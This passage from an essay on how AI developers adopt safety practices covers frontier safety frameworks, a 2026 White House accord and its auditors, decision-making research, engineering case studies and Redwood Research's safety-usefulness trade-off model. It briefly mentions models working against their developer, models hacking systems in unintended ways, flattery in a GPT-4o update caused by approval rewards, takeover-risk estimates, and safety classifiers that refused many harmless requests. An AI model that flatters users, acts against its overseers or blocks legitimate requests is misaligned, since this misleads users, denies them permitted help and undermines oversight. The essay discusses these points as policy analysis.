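Lawmakers used the same outline. Signatories of the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 became law that September, about two years after such frameworks began as one company's voluntary policy. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes their thresholds.

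Anthropic published a framework for complying with the California law in the second half of December 2025, just before the law took effect on January 1, 2026. The law leaves much of a framework's content to the developer, and Anthropic substantially revised its scaling policy in February 2026. Other governments may borrow from California, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices in implementing the law to matter in the rest of the US and abroad.

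### An accord in about a week

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a more recent test. It covers AI in general despite its name, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for the technology (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

By September 2026, the cybersecurity test incidents had made the problem obvious, and the politics had also shifted. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. Congressional elections were five weeks away. But Trump opposed new regulation, so a proposal had to be voluntary to succeed.

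Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the AI industry pledge and circulated it before a White House lunch on September 29. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner for China's president the previous week. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg talked at the dinner with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who was seated next to him. He then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, before circulating the draft. Huang gathered support among the lunch guests. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the pledge. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

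Zuckerberg acted as one of Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, though they usually spend years on their proposals. He could move so fast because the parts already existed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Large companies already oversee their finances in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee. The only part that clearly comes from the events of 2026 is a promise to ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

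The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, give the resulting schedule:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
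| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The commitments remain voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit. A company could therefore meet the December deadline with only a signed contract. Four weeks is also very little time to design a new kind of audit, so the companies will probably choose from the kinds already available.

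### Which auditors were ready

Several forms of outside review were already available or proposed. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) described the competition to become a trusted overseer of AI 11 days before the accord. METR had already investigated the Hugging Face breach, and the contractor Booz Allen evaluated AI systems for its clients. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. OpenAI's incident-reporting plan assigned the more complex cases to outside auditors.

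According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires annual independent audits of frontier developers. California created a register of auditors and a process for writing audit standards, and Virginia ordered a study of how to license auditors. The Coalition, which advised on some of these measures, compares the new auditors to accounting firms.

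Anthropic has publicly taken up the most of these options. On September 12, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. They would have roughly the same access as a company's own risk staff and the right to publish what they find. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would evaluate Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that a METR team was getting employee-like access and that SecureBio was also working as an evaluator. Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on the arrangement, writes that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic compared it to the examiners whom regulators station in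 large banks.

METR was ready, but it did not win over everyone. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies, and that critics had attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. One of METR's lead investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. In Kingdon's terms, METR had the proposal and the expertise but was weaker in the political stream. The administration may find it easier to accept an accounting or consulting firm with less AI experience.

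Nobody has settled what an audit should include. Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo thought that auditors who work alongside a company's staff would come to see them as friends, and that a company that reserves the right to redact findings has already undermined the audit. Amodei had ruled out redacting a finding just because it was unfavorable.

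The first results partly support the worry. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that important evidence was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

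Funding is another difficulty. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Desai (2026) says in *Schellman CEO* that the accord has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, but Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if accreditation were required.

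### Would they have done it anyway?

Deadlines may only affect when companies announce decisions they have already made. A company that has decided to publish a policy may wait for a summit because it will get more credit there.

Deadlines clearly don't explain adoption in some cases. Anthropic published its 2023 policy with no deadline to meet, and OpenAI had announced its own before Bletchley. Google DeepMind's framework came out before companies signed the Seoul commitments, so the summit affected its timing at most. Anthropic also chose Accenture 11 days before the accord. Anthropic's October update cites the company's own earlier commitment as well as the accord, and the company had been working with METR for a year.

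The objection is less convincing for the companies that came later. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had all sent safety policies to the British government in 2023 and could have published their frameworks at any time in the following year, but they published them just before the deadline. If they had decided to do so at Seoul, a summit still prompted the decision. xAI released an unfinished draft, which is hard to explain if the company had already settled on a framework.

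All 12 companies on METR's list made the Seoul commitments. Signing may have caused them to publish frameworks, or companies willing to publish one may simply have been willing to sign too. Eight other companies signed without producing a framework, which is slight evidence against the second explanation because willingness to sign evidently didn't guarantee a framework. A proper test would need similar companies that never had the chance to sign, but there are too few frontier developers.

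Deadlines therefore seem to matter more to companies that adopt a practice later than to those that invent it. Under the accord, if a signatory hires an evaluator it has worked with for years and gives it the same access as before, the deadline will have changed only what the arrangement is called. If a company with no such history signs its first contract in the last week of December, it probably did so because of the deadline.

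### What the next deadlines should bring

New safety practices are likely to cluster around deadlines and follow whatever template is available at the time. For the accord, most announcements will probably come in the second half of December and late January. Companies are likely to hire mostly existing evaluators, consultants and assurance firms, and the first audits will probably resemble the model evaluations, security assessments and financial audits those firms already perform. Minimum internal standards are likely to borrow heavily from the frontier safety frameworks. The prediction would be wrong if adoption were spread evenly over the year, or if companies facing the same deadline developed very different kinds of oversight, each suited to its own risks.

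## Why advocates with a finished solution win, and when they lose

When companies had to publish a safety framework by February 2025, most filled in an outline that already existed. Managers in other industries do much the same without a deadline, because they would rather adopt something they can see working than pay somebody to invent it. An internal advocate, meaning an employee who puts time and reputation into getting a practice adopted, therefore has a good reason to finish the practice before asking for it. Having a finished practice doesn't always help. OpenAI held back a text watermark that worked, and Boeing left the 737 MAX without a safety system that it had already put on another aircraft.

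### How often managers start from an existing idea

*The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes* (Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret, 1976) analyzes 25 important decisions, such as an airline's purchase of a jet and a radio station's dismissal of a star announcer. They were drawn from the work of more than 50 teams of master's students over five years. Each team spent three to six months studying an organization and reconstructing one of its decisions, mostly from interviews.

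They classified each solution by how much work it still needed. A given solution was complete before the process began. A ready-made solution, such as the jet, was one the organization found already complete during the process. A modified solution was a finished product that the organization adapted, and a custom-made solution had to be designed for the occasion. The last column below counts the rounds of evaluation and approval.

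| Type of solution | Decisions | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Given | 4 | 2.8 |
| Ready-made | 2 | 2.0 |
| Modified | 5 | 6.4 |
| Custom-made | 14 | 4.8 |

Most of the solutions were custom-made, but this is weak evidence against the idea that finished solutions win. Mintzberg and colleagues chose decisions that the organizations considered strategic, and many concerned things that nobody sells ready-made, such as a new beer or an airport runway. In all 14 custom cases, the organization developed only one complete solution, apparently because design is slow and expensive, so whoever got the first design funded never had to compete with a second.

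For *The Conduct of Decision Making*, Nutt (1986) interviewed two executives about each decision he studied and was able to reconstruct the stages of 73. In 83% of cases, the executives settled on the features of a concrete plan early. They bought an off-the-shelf solution from a vendor or consultant in 30% of cases and copied a single admired organization in another 20%. They set out to create something new in only 15%.

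These figures also qualify the garbage can model, in which people often have a solution before they find a problem for it. Nutt found that 62% of decisions went from problem to solution, while 35% began with someone's pet idea or an opportunity. Most of these managers had a real problem, but they turned to a ready-made solution soon after noticing it.

In *Surprising but true*, Nutt (1999) extended the work to 356 decisions in the United States and Canada and checked their outcomes after two years.

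| How the decision started | Share of decisions | In full use after two years |
|---|---|---|
| With a ready-made idea | 37% | 42% |
| With the analysis of a problem | 26% | 44% |
| With an objective | 30% | 58% |
| With a comparison showing that performance fell short | 7% | 92% |

Starting from a ready-made idea was the most common approach and the least successful. In one case, an air-conditioning manufacturer accepted another company's idea for a solar heat pump and spent eight years failing to build a key part. It gave up only when falling energy prices removed the reason for the project.

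Nutt counted a decision as successful if people used the result, whether or not it did any good. The ready-made ideas he studied often came from managers powerful enough to impose them, so the 42% may not apply to an engineer's proposal that had to withstand years of skeptical questions. Still, the table is a reason not to assume that a proposal is right because it was adopted.

### Why a finished solution has the advantage

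A finished solution takes less of decision-makers' attention. Given and ready-made solutions went through two or three rounds of evaluation and approval on average, compared with almost five for custom-made ones. These averages are rough because only six decisions had given or ready-made solutions, but the difference makes sense. People buying a jet, for example, don't have to approve each stage of its design.

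Modified solutions needed the most rounds, probably because the organization first had to choose a product and then decide how to change it. This is a problem for safety researchers whose technique works on a small research model, because they may think of it as finished when the team that runs the production model expects to spend months adapting it.

A finished solution also lets people see what they would be getting. Nutt found that executives who copied another organization liked being able to picture the practice in operation. At one hospital, the trustees were wary of opening a burn unit because insurers would not cover its full cost. The chief executive showed them how endowments and other sources could cover it, described how other hospitals had benefited, and came back with results from a pilot. An advocate at an AI developer can similarly run a new filter on last week's traffic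 and report how many harmless requests it would have blocked. A colleague proposing a research project on the same risk has no such results to show and can only argue for it.

The third advantage, familiar from the garbage can model, is that the available solution influences how people describe the problem. Mintzberg and colleagues found that managers may hesitate to take up a problem with no apparent solution, and may be just as reluctant to use a new idea that doesn't solve a problem. They are more likely to act when they can match the two. Until then, a problem can go unaddressed for a long time. One organization accumulated weak signals for 25 years before a stronger signal prompted it to act.

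The match can narrow people's view of the problem. If a team offers a classifier that catches questions about biological weapons, leaders will tend to think of the danger as a matter of bad questions. They may then spend less time on the risk that a model gives extended help with laboratory work that looks ordinary. Something like this happened at the air-conditioning company, where nobody asked whether a different product would suit the business better once the chief executive had accepted the heat pump.

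The optimising account, in which finished solutions win because they are less likely to fail, is only partly true. Managers considered several options in fewer than 20% of the decisions Nutt studied, even though decisions with several options succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. Developing a second option takes time, but an organization looking for the best solution would surely do it more often.

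### How advocates sell an issue

Somebody still has to bring the solution to the people who can approve it, which researchers call issue selling. *Selling Issues to Top Management* (Dutton and Ashford, 1993) starts from the premise that top managers' time and attention are critical but limited, and uses issue selling to help explain which issues get that attention.

*Moves that matter* (Dutton, 2001) examined 82 accounts of managers trying to sell an issue. According to a summary in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*, the managers described three kinds of move. They packaged the issue, for instance by making a business case or connecting it to a goal leaders already had. They involved colleagues and superiors, formally and informally. They also attended to the process by using formal channels, learning about the issue before raising it, and judging when to persist.

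An advocate who wants a new test for hacking ability could connect it to revenue by presenting it as something large customers will ask about. The head of sales would be a useful ally. Quarterly planning would be a better time to propose the test than the week before a launch, because the budget is still open and nobody has to delay anything.

*Reading the wind* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 1997) found that when middle managers judged whether a proposal was worth making, they looked most often for top managers who were willing to listen and for a supportive culture. If employees at an AI developer do the same, leaders who seem unreceptive will hear few proposals and may conclude that their staff have none.

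The 82 accounts all came from one organization, and people were explaining their own successes and failures after the fact. Nutt's figures are better evidence of what works, because he recorded whether organizations were still using the result two years later.

Ohio State University's *Effective Decision-Making Tactics* (1998) summarizes Nutt's findings from 376 decisions. Persuasion, in which a manager explains the benefits of a change, succeeded less than half the time. Top managers used it in 49% of their decisions and middle managers in 31%. In the tactic Nutt called intervention, a manager first shows that the organization is doing worse than comparable ones, then suggests realistic ways to close the gap. Intervention succeeded about 90% of the time, but managers used it in only about 8% of decisions.

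In Cyert and March's terms, intervention raises the aspiration level until current performance counts as a failure. Leaders then search for a solution, and the advocate already has one to offer. At an AI developer, an advocate using persuasion would tell leaders that a new safeguard will make the model safer, while one using intervention would show them that competitors' models resist 95% of a standard set of attacks and their own resists 70%, to use invented figures.

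The 90% figure probably overstates how well the tactic works. It rests on only a few dozen decisions, and managers who can gather good comparisons may also have better proposals or more authority. In Nutt's 1999 article, every intervention by a top manager led to full use, compared with 75% of those by middle managers. Even the middle managers' rate was far higher than the rate for persuasion.

### Selling AI ethics inside technology companies

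*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is a study of people whose jobs required them to persuade others to adopt safety practices. It draws on interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI, mostly at large technology companies. The study is dated because its subjects dealt largely with fairness and bias, and it appeared before any developer had published a frontier safety framework. It is still useful because it describes advocates' daily work, which published policies rarely do.

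Most product teams were friendly, but they had a launch date, and the product managers who controlled time and money often resisted anything that threatened the date. Ethics workers said their suggestions had much more effect when a team consulted them while it was still designing the product. Many teams came to them only after training the model, when a serious change would delay the launch.

Performance measures caused a related problem. One intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that slowing some content down would lose less money than leaving it alone. He never saw evidence strong enough to persuade anyone. The company's data systems were poorly suited to producing such evidence, and the company kept prioritizing growth by default while people looked for it.

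Some ethics workers responded much as Dutton's managers did. One, whom the study calls Kate, picked up each team's jargon and rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics". She told teams she was there to help them make a better product. Another, Dave, found out who had the most influence on a team and made sure that person was in the room when he presented results. Others made their tools as easy to use as possible.

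The tools that ethics workers recommended were often less finished than they looked. When offered software for measuring fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often neither the law nor the research gave an answer, so although the software worked, the solution was incomplete for engineers, who needed a number to aim for.

Reorganizations made it harder to keep allies; one intern had three bosses in three months. An advocate who depends on personal relationships has to start again after each reshuffle, but a required review stays in place. In Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), Ali argues for such requirements because product teams can ignore an ethics worker who approaches them as an equal. She describes companies where the product team fills in an impact assessment early and the ethics team reviews it, though she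 warns that this can turn into box-checking.

The sample has weaknesses. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Only four of the people interviewed worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI, so the study covers how ethics workers saw product teams much better than how product teams saw ethics workers. One director told the interviewer that he had never needed the fairness team, since small teams could not audit every product and launches already had their own reviews. He may have been complacent, but he was right about the limits of a small team.

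### Ground proximity warning and Microsoft's security push

In the late 1960s Don Bateman, an engineer whose employer later became part of Honeywell, began working on a device to stop pilots from flying mechanically sound aircraft into the ground. His ground proximity warning system used the radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. The system set off an alarm in the cockpit if the ground was approaching too fast.

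On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Later that month, the FAA required large airliners to carry ground proximity warning systems and gave airlines about a year to install them.

Three weeks is too short to write an aviation rule from scratch, so officials had presumably been considering one already. But the crash seems to have determined the timing, and Bateman's work gave the FAA an existing device to require. The rule also covered every large US airline, so none had to pay for something its competitors could skip.

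The pattern repeated 20 years later. The original device sensed only the ground below the aircraft, so it gave little warning of steep ground ahead. When an American Airlines flight hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, Bateman's team was already developing a version that compared the aircraft's position with a digital terrain map. American soon began installing the new version, and in 2000 the FAA issued a rule requiring such systems.

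In 2001, the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through flaws in Microsoft's web server software, and the research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both to look for alternatives. On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees a memo telling them to put security ahead of new features.

Microsoft already had a small group, the Secure Windows Initiative, that taught programmers to avoid security flaws and helped them review their code. Two of its engineers, Michael Howard and David LeBlanc, had just published a manual on the subject. Within weeks of the memo, the Windows division stopped work on new features, and about 8,500 people took training and searched existing code for flaws.

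This solution was less complete than Bateman's. The group had teaching material and methods for working out how an attacker might get in, but it was far too small to check all of Windows on its own. Microsoft turned the work into a full set of steps, the Security Development Lifecycle, but didn't make it mandatory until 2004, after two more damaging worms. Even so, the company could hardly have been training thousands of people in February if it had started from nothing in January.

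Gates gave the security group support from the top of the company, which Ali's ethics workers lacked. Someone had once told Dave that everything would change if a chief executive made ethics one of the company's main metrics. Before the worms, Microsoft's security staff, like the ethics workers, had relied heavily on persuading product teams one at a time.

### Text watermarks at OpenAI and Google

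A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's writing that a computer can detect but a reader can't. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from a list of candidates, each with its own probability. Suppose two words are equally likely. A secret key assigns each of them a number between 0 and 1, and the model picks the word with the higher number. The choice looks random to anyone without the key. But the numbers of the chosen words will average about 2/3, while in ordinary text they would average 1/2. After 300 such choices, the difference is about ten standard deviations, too large to plausibly be chance.

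The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked on a more general version of this method at OpenAI, which had a working prototype by late 2022. In August 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had been debating for about two years whether to release it. According to internal documents, the watermark was 99.9% effective on long enough passages. Google added its version, SynthID, to its Gemini chatbot in May 2024.

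| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Working prototype by late 2022 | In use in Gemini from May 2024 |
| Evidence about users | In a survey, nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not | In a live test of about 20 million responses, ratings did not change noticeably |
| Leadership | Altman encouraged the work but did not push for release | Leaders had already approved SynthID for images |
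| Status | Still unreleased in August 2024 | In use, with the code public since October 2024 |

OpenAI and Google measured different things about their users. OpenAI asked people how they would react to a watermark they knew about. Google compared ratings of responses with and without one, which shows that the watermark did not make the writing worse. The comparison doesn't show how students would behave if they knew a teacher could catch them. Google may therefore have underestimated the loss of users, while OpenAI may have overestimated it, because people often say they will leave a product and then stay.

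OpenAI also gave reasons unrelated to losing customers. Someone can remove the watermark by asking another model to reword the text. The company also worried that detection would stigmatize people who use ChatGPT to help them write in a second language. These are serious objections, and the optimising account explains this refusal fairly well, because a watermark may not be worth much if it stays on honest users' text but determined cheats remove it.

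But Google faced the same technical weakness and released its watermark anyway. One difference is that OpenAI's ChatGPT was the market leader, with many more users to lose. Outside pressure was also weak. In July 2023, both companies had promised the White House that they would develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, but not text. The EU's AI Act does require providers to make generated text detectable where technically feasible. If regulators enforce that requirement on everyone, OpenAI's users will have less reason to leave for a rival without a watermark, at least in Europe.

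### Synthetic airspeed on the 737 MAX

Aircraft have sensors that measure airspeed and the angle at which the wing meets the air. A synthetic airspeed system calculates airspeed from other aircraft data. If the result differs from the measured airspeed, the system can warn the pilots that a sensor has failed. Boeing had put such a system on its 787.

Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer who worked on cockpit systems, wanted one on the 737 MAX too. In an internal complaint that *The Seattle Times* reported in 2019, he wrote that managers had rejected the idea because of its cost and its possible effect on pilot training. Training was a sensitive subject because Boeing was selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without time in a simulator, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if they did need simulator time.

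Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single angle sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Ewbank acknowledged that nobody could be sure synthetic airspeed would have prevented the crashes. It might have detected the bad sensor, depending on how Boeing connected it to the rest of the aircraft.

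Boeing later agreed to develop an additional check on the angle sensors, after European regulators pressed for one. In December 2022, Congress required such a system on the MAX fleet, including aircraft already in service. Something similar to Ewbank's proposal was therefore eventually adopted through a government requirement, as Bateman's device had been.

The 787 is a useful comparison because the company and the basic technology were the same. The 787 was a new design, and its pilots needed new training anyway. On the MAX, the same idea threatened a promise Boeing had already made to its customers. Ewbank had a finished solution by most standards, but he was asking managers to reopen a decision that much of the aircraft's appeal depended on.

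### What separated the wins from the losses

| Practice | What it threatened | Pressure to adopt it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground proximity warning, 1974 | Airlines' budgets | A crash, then an FAA rule | Required |
| Microsoft's security push, 2002 | New features and release dates | Two worms and an order from Gates | Adopted |
| Synthetic airspeed on the 787 | Little, since the aircraft was new | No major crisis | Adopted |
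| Synthetic airspeed on the 737 MAX | The promise of no simulator training | None before the crashes | Refused |
| Watermark in Gemini | Little that Google had measured | No major crisis | Adopted |
| Watermark in ChatGPT | Users who might leave for a rival | Some public demand, but no rule | Held back |

A finished solution seems to win without a crisis when it doesn't threaten anything leaders have promised or are afraid of losing. When it does, the advocate also needs a visible failure or an order from someone who can overrule the objectors. This pattern comes from six well-known cases, and six others might show a different one. It agrees with the findings of Boonstra (2004). *An empirical taxonomy of IS decision-making processes* examined 20 decisions about information systems and found that urgency and the number and power of the people with a stake were among the five factors that most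 affected how those decisions went.

The optimising account can explain the two refusals as judgments about cost. It explains the timing of the wins less well. Airliners had been flying into the ground for decades before TWA 514, so one more crash should have changed the FAA's estimate of the danger only slightly. Microsoft's customers had also suffered from security flaws well before 2001. In both cases, the problem and much of the solution had existed for years, and what changed was how many important people were paying attention.

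The practical lesson for safety staff at an AI developer is to find out early what a practice would threaten. If it would delay a launch that the chief executive has already announced, a better prototype won't help much. It may be wiser to aim for the next model, or to keep the practice in working order until an incident makes leaders more willing to listen. But people may be hurt during the wait, and the practice will stay usable only if somebody pays to maintain it.

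Nobody knows how often finished solutions lose, because most that lose leave no public record. Ewbank's proposal became known after two crashes and a complaint, and OpenAI's survey became known because a newspaper obtained it. Nutt asked a senior official at each organization to suggest a decision, so his samples would have missed proposals that went no further than a middle manager. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms had made recommendations that were never carried out, but that is a share of auditors and doesn't show what share of recommendations failed.

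## How cost and added work decide which techniques are adopted

A safety practice has drawbacks even when it doesn't threaten a launch date or a promise to customers. It may use computing power, take up engineers' time or annoy users, and a developer will accept only so much of this for safety. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, bases a simple model on this limit in the organization's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026).

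### Shlegeris's trade-off model

In the model, a developer trades off safety against usefulness whenever it deploys an AI system. Usefulness means whatever the developer wants from the system, such as revenue or faster research. The developer's safety budget is the amount of usefulness it is willing to give up, and within that budget it chooses the measures that reduce the most risk per unit of usefulness lost.

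Someone who wants more safety can improve the techniques, so that they achieve more for the same sacrifice, or persuade the developer to sacrifice more. With a slightly larger sacrifice, the developer can add a few more safeguards. If it is willing to sacrifice much more, it might decide not to train or release a model whose risks it can't control.

Shlegeris thinks two kinds of developer would behave like this. One agrees with the safety advocate about the risks but is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor is only a year behind. The other cares much less about the risks but will make concessions up to some limit. For example, if valuable employees threaten to quit, the company might offer them any changes they like up to a fixed total cost. The employees would pick the changes they think reduce risk most within that limit, and because they work there, they could check that the company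 keeps its word.

This is the optimising account with a budget added. Surprisingly, it implies that a rushed but reasonable developer should spend more on safety as it becomes more capable, as long as each further advance is worth less to it than the last. Shlegeris expects the effect to be weak in practice, because advances leak to competitors through products, new hires and conversations at parties.

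### An example with four techniques

Suppose a developer has a safety budget of 10 and can choose from four techniques. All the figures are invented.

| Technique | Safety gained | Cost | Safety per unit of cost | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 1.5 | None |
| B | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | Burdens another team |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Answers last month's visible failure |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2.0 | None |

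An optimiser chooses A, B and D, which use the whole budget and give 18 units of safety. A satisficer who started looking because of last month's failure chooses C and stops looking, which gives one unit of safety and uses a tenth of the budget.

Shlegeris's two remedies work only on the optimiser. If the budget rises from 10 to 11, the optimiser adds C and reaches 19 units. If researchers halve the cost of A, the optimiser can also afford C, with two units of budget left over. Neither change affects the satisficer, who never looked at A and was not short of money. An advocate would do better to connect A to the failure everyone remembers, or to raise the standard for what counts as fixed.

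Technique B's cost of 2 covers only the safety team's share, and the other team has to do some work too. If that work costs 3 units and has to come out of the same budget, B costs 5 in total, and the best choice becomes A, C and D for 14 units. A safety team that wanted to avoid an argument with its colleagues would choose the same three, so an outsider who learns that the developer turned down B can't tell whether the reason was the total cost or the wish to avoid an argument.

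### When other people decide what counts as safe

Shlegeris thinks the model stops working when the pressure on a developer comes from people whose beliefs differ from the advocate's, because the developer then spends its budget on satisfying those people. In the example, C could be an excellent choice for a company that wants to calm its staff, because everyone has heard of the failure it addresses.

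The distortion depends on who applies the pressure. Employees who haven't thought much about the subject will be satisfied by whatever sounds right. Outside assessors have to defend their conclusions to an audience, so they concentrate on what they can justify to it, and the company works on the same things. Governments usually have to name the required measures in advance, choose them partly by what an inspector can verify, and resist lobbying while writing the rules.

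In these cases, Shlegeris advises judging a measure by how much effort getting the company to adopt it would take. The cost to the company is still important, but it may matter less than whether people can understand the request, which groups like it and how easily someone can check the result. The elements that all the frontier safety frameworks share are easy to understand, have support and are easy to check.

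A law that limited the risk itself would avoid the problem, because each company could then meet the limit in the cheapest way. Shlegeris considers such a law implausible. He expects companies to run something like a 10% or 20% risk of an AI takeover each year, and he thinks a government that believed this would do something much more drastic than debate whether to allow 10% or 20%. He therefore expects any official assessment that finds the risk acceptable to be wrong. This part of the argument depends on his very high estimate. If the true risk were a fraction of a percent, a legal limit would be easier to imagine, though the risk would still be hard to measure.

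### The argument over "Ten people on the inside"

Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025) considers what people could do with almost no budget. It imagines a developer that talks about AI risk but does not take seriously the danger of its own models working against it, although ten of its employees do. Like many startups, the company lets staff start projects on their own initiative, but these ten have little political capital and can hope at best that the company will find it easier to leave them alone than to fire them.

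In the scenario Shlegeris described, safety staff at an AI company would have to use measures that need few resources, and he sometimes imagined the staff having 3% of the company's computing power. The measures would also have to be very easy for everyone else to comply with, because the company would remove anything that made other people's work harder. He therefore favored techniques that keep most of the complexity inside one team.

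Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that "approximately zero useful things" meet the second condition. He thought Shlegeris was vastly underestimating how complicated production systems are and how many constraints the companies that build them face. Another commenter agreed, saying that people in a rushed company move on as soon as something barely works, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that justifies the risk of breaking it.

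Shah soon allowed one exception. The ten could review the company's internal use of its models after the fact, which would make some people's work harder but probably not by much. They could also combine the review with analyses the company wanted anyway.

One commenter worried that a company might wall its teams off from one another, which would keep the ten from inspecting risky work. Shah answered that poor information flow is normal in any fast-moving organization with more than 1,000 people, and that a company has to work actively just to make it less terrible. He admitted he might be relying too heavily on his experience at Google, but he would bet that more employees of Anthropic and OpenAI would agree than disagree. When he had spoken of making the ten's work harder, he had partly meant that they would have to pester other people for information.

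They also disagreed about the 3%. Ten out of about 1,000 researchers is a share of about 1%. A commenter who had argued for the higher figure thought the group could get more than its share, because some of its requests would make sense for several reasons. Shah thought 0.3% was more likely, since the company would value the group's work less than other research. But he didn't think this mattered much, because a team can do useful safety work with 0.3%.

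So the dispute was really about colleagues' time. Shah's objection seems right for a large company with a mature product, but weaker for measures that affect only a developer's internal systems. One reply was that Google's production systems are more complicated than most. That was a fair point in early 2025, but it has become less persuasive as other developers have grown.

In 2026, Shlegeris still thought it reasonably likely that a few insiders would substantially reduce the risk by installing techniques that need little money or work. But he was less enthusiastic about this route than when he wrote *Ten people on the inside*, and relatively keener on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. He also worried that seeing things from a company's perspective had made him think too much about what people can do with little influence. That perspective had advantages too, since staff at AI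 companies often complain that safety researchers suggest impractical things.

### A safety technique that improved the product

The trade-off model's single number for cost covers at least four things: money (mostly spent on computing power), delay, lost users and work imposed on other people. Shlegeris suggests that one could convert them all into lost speed, for example by treating a measure as equivalent to a 20% slowdown in everything the developer does. Companies rarely do this, and the four have affected adoption quite differently.

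Training from human feedback added little burden on most of these counts. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which behavior was better. They trained a program to predict the answers and used its predictions as a reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. The researchers saw the method as useful for safety because it gives a system a goal that people can recognize but can't write down.

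OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and in January 2022 it made these InstructGPT models the default in its service for programmers. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For the largest version, the additional training took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The method also required about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. Scores on some standard tests fell, a loss that the researchers called an alignment tax, but they recovered most of it by mixing in some of the original kind of training. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT later that year, and other developers adopted it too.

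In Shlegeris's terms, human feedback needed hardly any safety budget because it made the product more useful. Its success is therefore very weak evidence of how much a developer will sacrifice for safety. A company that relies on profitable safety techniques may also develop them in whatever direction makes money. For example, rewarding a model for users' approval, a form of human feedback, contributed to the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

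### What Anthropic paid for its classifiers

Anthropic's safety classifiers are separate AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the prototype resisted months of attempts to defeat it. But it refused so many harmless requests and used so much computing power that it "might not be practical to deploy".

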